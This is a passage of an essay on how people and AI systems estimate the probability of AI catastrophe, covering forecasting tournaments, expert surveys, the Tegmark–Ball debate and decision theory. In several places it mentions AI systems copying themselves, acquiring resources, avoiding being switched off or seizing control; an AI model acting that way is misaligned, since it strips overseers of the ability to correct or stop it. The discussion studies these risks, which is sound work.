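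Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including the published surveys, which makes their close agreement less impressive than if they had reached it independently. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Two patterns are harder to explain as simple repetition, though neither shows that the models have information people lack. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed, but they put a higher upper limit on the risk.

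AIRO uses a more exact question and lets its models search for evidence, so its numbers are more useful than these. But a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe will find other people's estimates. An AI that copies market prices at least relies on traders who lose money if they are wrong, whereas nobody has lost money by giving a wrong p(doom).

### Questions on which AI forecasters are unproven

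Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, he lists kinds of question to which this success may not extend, and these are the kinds that matter most for existential risk.

About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Yet people who dislike a bare p(doom) often ask for conditional forecasts, such as the risk with and without a pause in AI development.

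Causal questions are harder, because a pause might be most likely in the worlds that are already most dangerous. A forecaster can try to isolate a policy's effect by considering many combinations of circumstances and changing only the policy in each. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. To check the results, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. Alexander hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in the game and in the world, though he concedes that the world is harder to predict.

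The remaining problem is that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before it appeared to do so. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think this shows any special weakness. But an AI that can't predict its successors' abilities is badly placed to estimate how dangerous they will be.

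### Smaller disasters as a test

AIRO forecasts harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI at several levels of severity, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees one advantage in this approach, which is that it also covers losses small enough for people to observe, and we might learn something about larger losses from them.

Several forecasts of this kind already have dates. The expert panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the same survey, superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

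The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were more pessimistic. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, and losses from unemployment or environmental harm might build up slowly rather than in one event. But if 2030 ends without such a catastrophe, these experts will look too pessimistic, and readers will have a reason to discount their views of larger dangers.

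Some of a forecaster's assumptions can also be checked before any disaster happens. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The forecasters expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but it already had. Someone who had accepted their reasoning would therefore have to raise their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, although the 1.5% figure itself remains untested.

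Whether small harms are evidence about extinction depends on how the two are connected. Small asteroid impacts are informative because the same physics governs large ones. The panel's forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to come most often from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A forecaster could predict power cuts very well without being able to predict whether AI systems will seize control from humanity.

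Smaller disasters could even make a much larger one less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters thought they would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed 10% of the world's people. If so, the century after a decade with several bad accidents might be safer than the century after a decade with none. Someone who predicted the accidents correctly would then be wrong to raise their p(doom) after each one.

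Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) add a mathematical objection in *The Probability Conflation*, arguing that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with assessing tail risks. Tournament questions are about whether something will pass a threshold, but the damage depends on how far past the threshold it goes. A small error in the probability of passing the threshold can become an enormous error in the estimated damage. Suppose the chance of an epidemic killing more than a given number of people is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If a forecaster says 1% when the truth is 2%, the error barely affects their Brier score. But the death toll with, say, a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is then four times as high as the forecaster thinks.

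This problem is serious for anyone who wants to infer the chance of a vast disaster from forecasts of small ones. It is less serious for extinction itself, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and the number of people who can die is limited. A decision-maker therefore needs a probability of extinction, and the difficulty is deriving it from the scored forecasts.

Good stand-in questions would therefore be about events on the route to catastrophe that people fear, not just any harm AI might cause. Carlsmith's fourth step, in which power-seeking systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, would qualify, but we would want to test forecasters before damage on that scale occurred. AIRO's misalignment incidents are less severe and could be checked sooner. If several AI systems answered the same hundreds of such questions, the comparison would resemble the most favourable row of the table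 for F and G, and could show which systems exaggerate the probability of rare harms. A system that did well would deserve some trust on how often AI briefly escapes control, but it would still have no record on whether people could regain control from a much more capable system.

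## Whether numbers reveal disagreement or conceal it

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction, but defenders think numbers are still useful, because people who refuse to state them hide how much they disagree. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute help to test this. In both, people with very different estimates argued for weeks or months while the researchers recorded their numbers.

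### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they forecast individually and then revised their forecasts in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts of the near future, good predictions of what other participants would say about the distant future, and reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

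The table shows the median estimates for AI, with the number of forecasters in brackets. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
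| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They were not a random sample of specialists. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously. Half of the experts also dropped out.

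The numbers revealed opinions that participants might have struggled to put into words. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Naming either one as the bigger threat would therefore have been misleading.

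The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is. Scott Alexander noticed in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that the two groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened.

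### Why few people changed their minds

The numbers also showed that neither side materially moved the other in four months, although participants could earn money by being persuasive (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. But someone without this bias would make the same forecasts if they expected AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

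Some participants blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and they began to think the problem might be solvable.

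McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. This can be roughly checked because a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would.

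| Extinction by AI | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is initially nine times the superforecasters', but only six times when everyone assumes AGI and just over twice with another century added. Timing therefore seems to explain a good deal of the disagreement. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 when everyone assumes AGI, so whether the assumption brings the groups closer depends on whether one compares their estimates by ratio or by subtraction. The survey also left "extinction" undefined, whereas the tournament had defined it.

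The estimates of 3% and 0.38% could also make the two groups look more divided than they were about what to do. Hadshar reports that when participants imagined giving an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, to reducing existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks.

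### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and a single subject. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the concerned participants 31. Each participant had to summarise an opponent's views in regular video calls, mostly with a moderator.

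Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
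| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's median. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe, as the study defined it, to a takeover by AI, so their estimate fell even though they may have been just as worried as before.

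Part of the gap between the groups comes from the definition, because many sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from more than 150 to 32, so the groups still disagreed very widely.

### The search for cruxes

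Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts taking about ten minutes, and developed four for closer study. Nearly all would have answers by the end of 2030.

The question that reduced disagreement the most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by then that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael.

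| METR's conclusion | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| The systems have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| The systems don't have them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the systems have the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake barely will. Both expect the systems to lack the abilities, which would reassure Yael. Weighing the two outcomes by how likely the pair think they are, the researchers expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

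A gap measured in percentage points can shrink much only if the concerned person lowers their estimate. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the 20-point gap would shrink by less than one point. Sceptics also could not expect a large rise without contradicting their present estimates, because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to finding evidence that raises their estimate to 1%.

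The answers to several often-debated questions would not have changed either group's median estimate. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Of the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, five well-known AI safety researchers. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

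### Slow change and more intelligent species

The groups' deeper differences were easier to state in words. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. Concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Humans, for example, contributed to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. When the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A reader who saw only the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 would not know that they expected this to happen at all.

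The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether concerned people trust such arguments on most subjects or only on AI, in which case they might be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself rather than from a general difference in outlook, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it will happen, whereas their opponents can point out that nothing like it ever has.

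Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that when the sceptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out an important one, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves often said that extinction requires many things to go wrong. People who disagree about which outcome requires many things to happen will give very different numbers, and the sceptics may not have fully understood this part of the disagreement.

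### Max Tegmark and Dean Ball

A number can be more useful when two people disagree about a policy and can't tell why. In October 2025, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI, opposed the ban. Tegmark and Ball discussed it the following month in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

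For more than an hour, Ball and Tegmark seemed to disagree mainly about how to regulate AI. Ball thought that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence, because it could require companies to show that their systems were safe, as drug makers must. They argued about whether America's drug regulator was a good model, and Tegmark kept finding points they agreed on.

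Then Shapira asked for their p(doom). Ball said "0.01% or something like that", and Tegmark said over 90%. These answers helped explain their positions, because a licensing system that delays useful inventions is much easier to justify if the risk is 9 in 10 than if it is 1 in 10,000. Shapira repeated Ball's figure as 0.1%, ten times too high, but the mistake hardly mattered because Tegmark's figure was so much higher.

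But the two men had estimated somewhat different things. Ball's figure was for AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark's was for humanity losing control if companies could legally release superintelligence without first showing that it was safe. Tegmark added that he was "actually quite optimistic", because he expected China not to allow a race to build it. His overall estimate of doom may therefore have been far below 90%.

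Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Although the number was low, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he took seriously the danger of people using AI to develop biological weapons.

Ball explained his low estimate better in the next few sentences of the debate. He suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the American government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released their drug either if they had known what it did. This gave Ball and Tegmark the specific question of whether a company would recognise the danger in time. Asking for numbers led them to that question,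 though the numbers alone would not have shown it.

Some of their policy dispute also had little to do with p(doom). Ball said he wouldn't worry much about the outcome if judges voted only on whether a new model would take over the world, though he would still oppose such a law. He worried more that a regulator would block good systems to protect jobs, which Tegmark agreed could happen.

### Equal totals and opposite policies

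Tegmark and Ball gave very different numbers, so their disagreement was obvious. Two people who give the same number can disagree just as strongly without noticing. Suppose A and B each consider two possible futures, one in which companies race recklessly to build advanced AI and one in which they are cautious.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reckless race | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of doom if there is a race | 90% | 20% |
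| Chance of doom if there is caution | 2% | 15% |
| Total chance of doom | 19.6% | 19.5% |

A's total is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 2% = 19.6%, and B's is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 15% = 19.5%. If they exchanged only these totals, they would think they agreed. But A believes that replacing a race with caution would lower the risk by 88 percentage points, and B believes it would lower it by only 5.

Suppose a treaty would make a race 10 percentage points less likely. A expects the treaty to reduce the total risk by 8.8 points and might campaign for it. B expects a reduction of only 0.5 points and might prefer to spend money on technical research, because B thinks even careful companies would probably fail about one time in seven. If a race then began anyway, A's p(doom) would rise to 90% and B's to only 20%. Newspapers might report that A had panicked, although neither person had changed their mind about how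 dangerous a race would be.

People with similar overall risk estimates can take very different positions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei at 10–25%. Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while Amodei runs Anthropic. They may disagree about what would happen if one careful company stopped, or about how much good AI could do, but readers can't tell which from their estimates.

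The adversarial collaboration compared participants' estimates with and without international agreements, by 2030, that halt research on making AI more capable for at least six months. The concerned group's median chance of catastrophe was 21.75% without such a pause and 9% with one. The sceptics' median was 0.10% without a pause and 0.09% with one. The pause therefore lowered the concerned group's median by more than half and the sceptics' by about a tenth.

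Rosenberg and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how much good a pause would do, because most participants also seem to have considered what a pause would imply about the world.

### Medians that nobody holds

A median can hide disagreement within a group, just as a total can hide it between two people. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 participants was the midpoint, 2.2%. Nobody had given that answer. It was about 18 times the typical sceptic's estimate and about a ninth of the typical concerned participant's. The mean, about 12%, describes the group no better.

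When a group is divided, its median can also depend on who a few of its members are. Suppose 51 members of a panel put the risk at 0.1% and 49 put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%. If the organisers replace two of the optimists with pessimists, the median becomes 20%, though 98 of the 100 members are the same. If instead every optimist in the original panel went down to 0.01% and every pessimist went up to 50%, the median would fall to 0.01%. The panel would then look less worried, though 49 of its members had become more worried.

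The 2023 survey of AI researchers has the same problem to a lesser degree. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, researchers' average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment in the next 100 years was 14.4%, nearly three times the median of 5%. A campaigner can accurately quote the average while an opponent accurately quotes the median. Readers would learn more from the share of researchers whose estimates fell in each range.

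*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that experts form two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and has a low p(doom), and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and has a high p(doom). If so, an average of their estimates combines two different views of what AI is.

### A survey of why AI experts disagree

That division comes from a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, many of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews.

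Experts who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. These correlations don't prove that there are two separate camps, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views.

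Field suspects that many sceptics are unfamiliar with AI safety research. For example, 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Among respondents who knew the concept of "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

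The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. When Field gave respondents a short text that included arguments for taking the danger seriously, their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read and argued about AI risk for far longer and hardly changed their views either, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for their low estimates.

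Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, not what probabilities they would give, and his results show how much disagreement words can hide. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which he calls a consensus, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both want researchers to be concerned.

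### When to ask for the components

If two people define doom the same way and reason consistently, very different estimates of p(doom) show that they disagree about the chance of at least one step towards it. Comparing estimates is therefore a quick way to detect a disagreement like Tegmark and Ball's. Similar estimates don't show that two people agree, because their differences over individual steps can cancel out, as they do for A and B.

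Which further numbers to ask for depends on the decision. A government considering a treaty needs A's and B's estimates of the risk with the treaty and without it. A charity choosing between campaigning and technical research also needs to know how likely they think a race is, and how often they expect careful developers to fail. A can't persuade B to support the treaty by defending the 20% estimate, because B already agrees with it.

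Sometimes the components do not explain a disagreement either. Rosenberg and colleagues collected dozens of conditional forecasts from each participant, and no single question about the years to 2030 explained more than a small part of the disagreement. They did not ask how estimates would change if several surprising things happened together, so better questions might explain more. But participants also disagreed about whether a long theoretical argument is good evidence, which the researchers learned only by reading the reasons people gave for their numbers.

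## Whether decisions depend on unstated probabilities

The economist Tyler Cowen declines to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity. In 2023 he argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

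Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well. If a 100-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, nobody could predict what its crew wanted, but most people would still worry. Listing 99 harmless explanations beside the deadly one wouldn't show that the danger was 1%, because the explanations might not be equally likely. Alexander asked whether "distant possibility" meant 33% (his own estimate at the time), 1%, or no particular number. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* added that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

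Cowen's advice to go ahead seems sensible only if disaster is fairly unlikely. Many people who defend quoting probabilities therefore think that he and everyone else who refuses to give one still act on one.

### An argument from consistent choices

Their argument has five steps:

1. People who make decisions about AI have to choose between options, and doing nothing is one of the options.
2. A rational person's preferences between options are consistent.
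3. Anyone with consistent preferences chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every outcome a value, and then picked the option with the highest expected value.
4. A person who refuses to state a probability of doom therefore still acts on one.
5. Other people can examine and correct that probability only if the person states it.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds at which someone would bet on it. He thought people are in a sense betting all the time. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability.

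The statistician Leonard Savage gave the third step its best-known form in 1954. He began with preferences alone and set several conditions on them. A person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. If two options have the same result whenever it rains, that result must not affect which option the person prefers. Savage proved that any preferences meeting all his conditions match exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a scale of values called utilities.

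Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) disagree with intelligence analysts, who often say that they can't put a number on their judgements. They argue that an analyst can always do so coherently, however subjective the judgement, although the number may turn out to be inaccurate.

### A break-even probability

Suppose a government declines to spend $10 billion on a programme that would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. It values the loss at $1 million for each of eight billion people, or $8,000 trillion in total. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the programme lowers it by 0.1 × *p*, so the benefit exceeds the cost when:

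0.1 × *p* × $8,000 trillion > $10 billion

This is true whenever *p* is above 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125%. A government that declines therefore seems to believe the risk is lower. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%, about 300 times as high. If a minister said nobody could know the risk and then turned the programme down, a critic could fairly ask why the minister was so confident it was below 1 in 80,000.

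But the minister may not be confident of that. The table shows how the implied probability changes with the government's other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Declining implies a probability below |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 80,000 |
| The government values each life at $10 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| The government ignores any change in risk smaller than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The programme cuts the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth | 1 in 800 |
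| The same money could save two million lives in another way | 1 in 400 |
| The programme is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount | any probability |

Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, a government could put the risk at 10% and still sensibly reject restrictions, so its rejection would not show that it thought AI was safe.

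How much a government spends on preventing a disaster depends on how likely it thinks the disaster is, how bad it thinks the disaster would be and what it expects the spending to achieve, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the probability. Savage separated probability from value by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. $100 is worth roughly the same to most people whether or not it rains tomorrow, but it would be worth nothing to anyone if humanity went extinct. Even a complete record of someone's financial choices might therefore not show whether they thought extinction was unlikely or just didn't mind it much.

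Choices also usually reveal a limit on a probability rather than its exact value. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) quotes John Maynard Keynes on Lloyd's of London, whose underwriters would insure against almost anything. Keynes noted that an underwriter doesn't need to know the probability of a shipwreck, only that the premium more than covers the risk. Similarly, if someone buys a ticket with a €100 prize for €30 and later sells it for €50, an observer can infer at most that they put the chance of winning between 30% and 50%.

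The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. A person who declines the programme must have some combination of beliefs and values that makes declining reasonable, and a critic can ask what it is. But they don't have to be acting on any particular probability of doom.

### Uncertainty without odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a new invention becoming obsolete. He added that people still have to act, and that they act as if they could calculate the odds.

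In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a simple case in which many people don't choose as if they had assigned probabilities. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether the prize is for drawing a red ball or a black one. Preferring that urn for red implies that the probability of drawing red from the other urn is below 50%, but preferring it for black implies that the same probability is above 50%, so no single probability fits both choices.

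Ellsberg's example shows that some people don't act on an unstated number. Defenders of Savage answer that these people are making a mistake, since they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the mystery urn, but Ellsberg thought they were being reasonable. The dispute is about whether the second step requires too much of a rational person, and observing more choices can't settle it.

Some disagreements about AI may depend on the same question. One commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* thinks people often disagree about AI risk because they disagree about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified. The commenter reads Cowen as saying that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of such uncertainty. On that reading, Cowen is recommending a general rule about new technology, which he could defend by its past results, rather than hiding a low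 p(doom). Alexander could still ask whether the rule makes sense for an invention that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

### Ranges of probability

A person can also represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities. If all anyone knows about an urn of 100 marbles is that between 30 and 50 are black, they can say only that the chance of drawing a black one is between 30% and 50%. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise credence. Isaac Levi developed the idea in the 1970s, and James Joyce has defended it since. Joyce compares a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each hold a precise credence. The person believes only what the whole committee agrees on.

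Supporters of imprecise credences argue that giving a single probability can imply more knowledge than a person has. Suppose someone knows nothing about 1,000 unrelated statements and gives each a 50% chance of being true. If they treat the statements as independent, they must be about 95% sure that between 469 and 531 are true, which is a strong belief for someone who knows nothing about any of them. Ha-Duong also notes that experts often feel uncomfortable when asked to divide 100 chips among the possible outcomes, and that when they rate each outcome separately, their ratings don't always add up to 100%.

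Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must nevertheless be precise. He imagined someone who is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against the event | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet on the event | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Accept both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Betting against the event is worthwhile for anyone whose credence is below 60%, and betting on it is worthwhile for anyone whose credence is above 40%. A person with a single credence will therefore accept at least one of the bets. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% can find a reason to refuse each, because betting against the event would lose $5 on average at 80%, and betting on it would lose $7.50 on average at 10%. If they refuse both, they give up the certain $5 they would gain by accepting both.

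One reply is that a person who knows both offers are coming should plan for them together. On every probability in their range, accepting both bets is better than refusing both. Elga objects that when the second offer arrives, the first is already past, so it shouldn't affect whether the second is a good bet. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that people have good reasons to carry out sensible plans, or that the decision rule is at fault, not the beliefs.

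Governments face something like Elga's bets, because they make many decisions about the same risk over the years. A government might refuse to tighten some rules on AI because the risk may be tiny, and refuse to loosen others because it may be large. Each refusal could be defensible on its own, even if making both changes would have left the country better off however large or small the risk was. Stating a number would help officials notice this, but so would considering the two decisions together.

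A more practical drawback of imprecise credences is that they can leave decisions about existential risk unsettled. Suppose a government's credence in extinction ranges from one in a million to 10%, and it is considering the $10 billion programme. At the bottom of the range, the expected benefit is $800 million, which is $9.2 billion less than the programme costs. At the top, the expected benefit is $80 trillion. The break-even figure of 1 in 80,000 lies inside the range, so the range alone doesn't determine whether the government should fund the programme.

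The government then needs a rule for choosing. IPCC (2007) describes two families of such rules, one that calculates an adjusted expected value for each option and another that accepts that people sometimes can't compare their options. They give different answers in this case:

- Levi allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so the government may either spend the money or keep it.
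- The economist Truman Bewley would have people stick to their existing plan unless every probability in the range favours a change. The government therefore shouldn't start the programme, but if it already funds the programme, it shouldn't stop.
- A government that judges each option by its worst expected result will keep the money.
- A government could also give some weight to the top of the range and the rest to the bottom. It should then spend the money if the weight on the top is more than about 1 in 8,700.

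The weight in the last rule is as hard to justify as a p(doom) and has much the same effect. Bewley's rule needs no weight, but its answer depends on what counts as the existing plan. In a dispute over AI, one side could say the existing plan is to let companies keep developing AI, while the other could say the existing plan is to keep the world without superintelligence.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

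Climate researchers had a similar argument around 2001, when the IPCC had to decide whether to attach probabilities to forecasts to the end of the century. It had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which it called "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence", and it said that none was a "best-guess". Its next assessment used them to project that the world would warm by between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, and readers couldn't tell whether 5.8°C was likely or almost impossible.

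In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. He expected that without probabilities, people would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that scientists should research all the possible outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest".

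Later that month, Wigley and Raper did what Schneider had predicted in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. Because the IPCC had given no probabilities, they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. They combined these with different assumptions about how the climate responds to emissions in 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They found a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and only a 0.6% chance that it would exceed 5.8°C. Another group, using different methods, put the 90% range at 1.1°C to 4.5°C.

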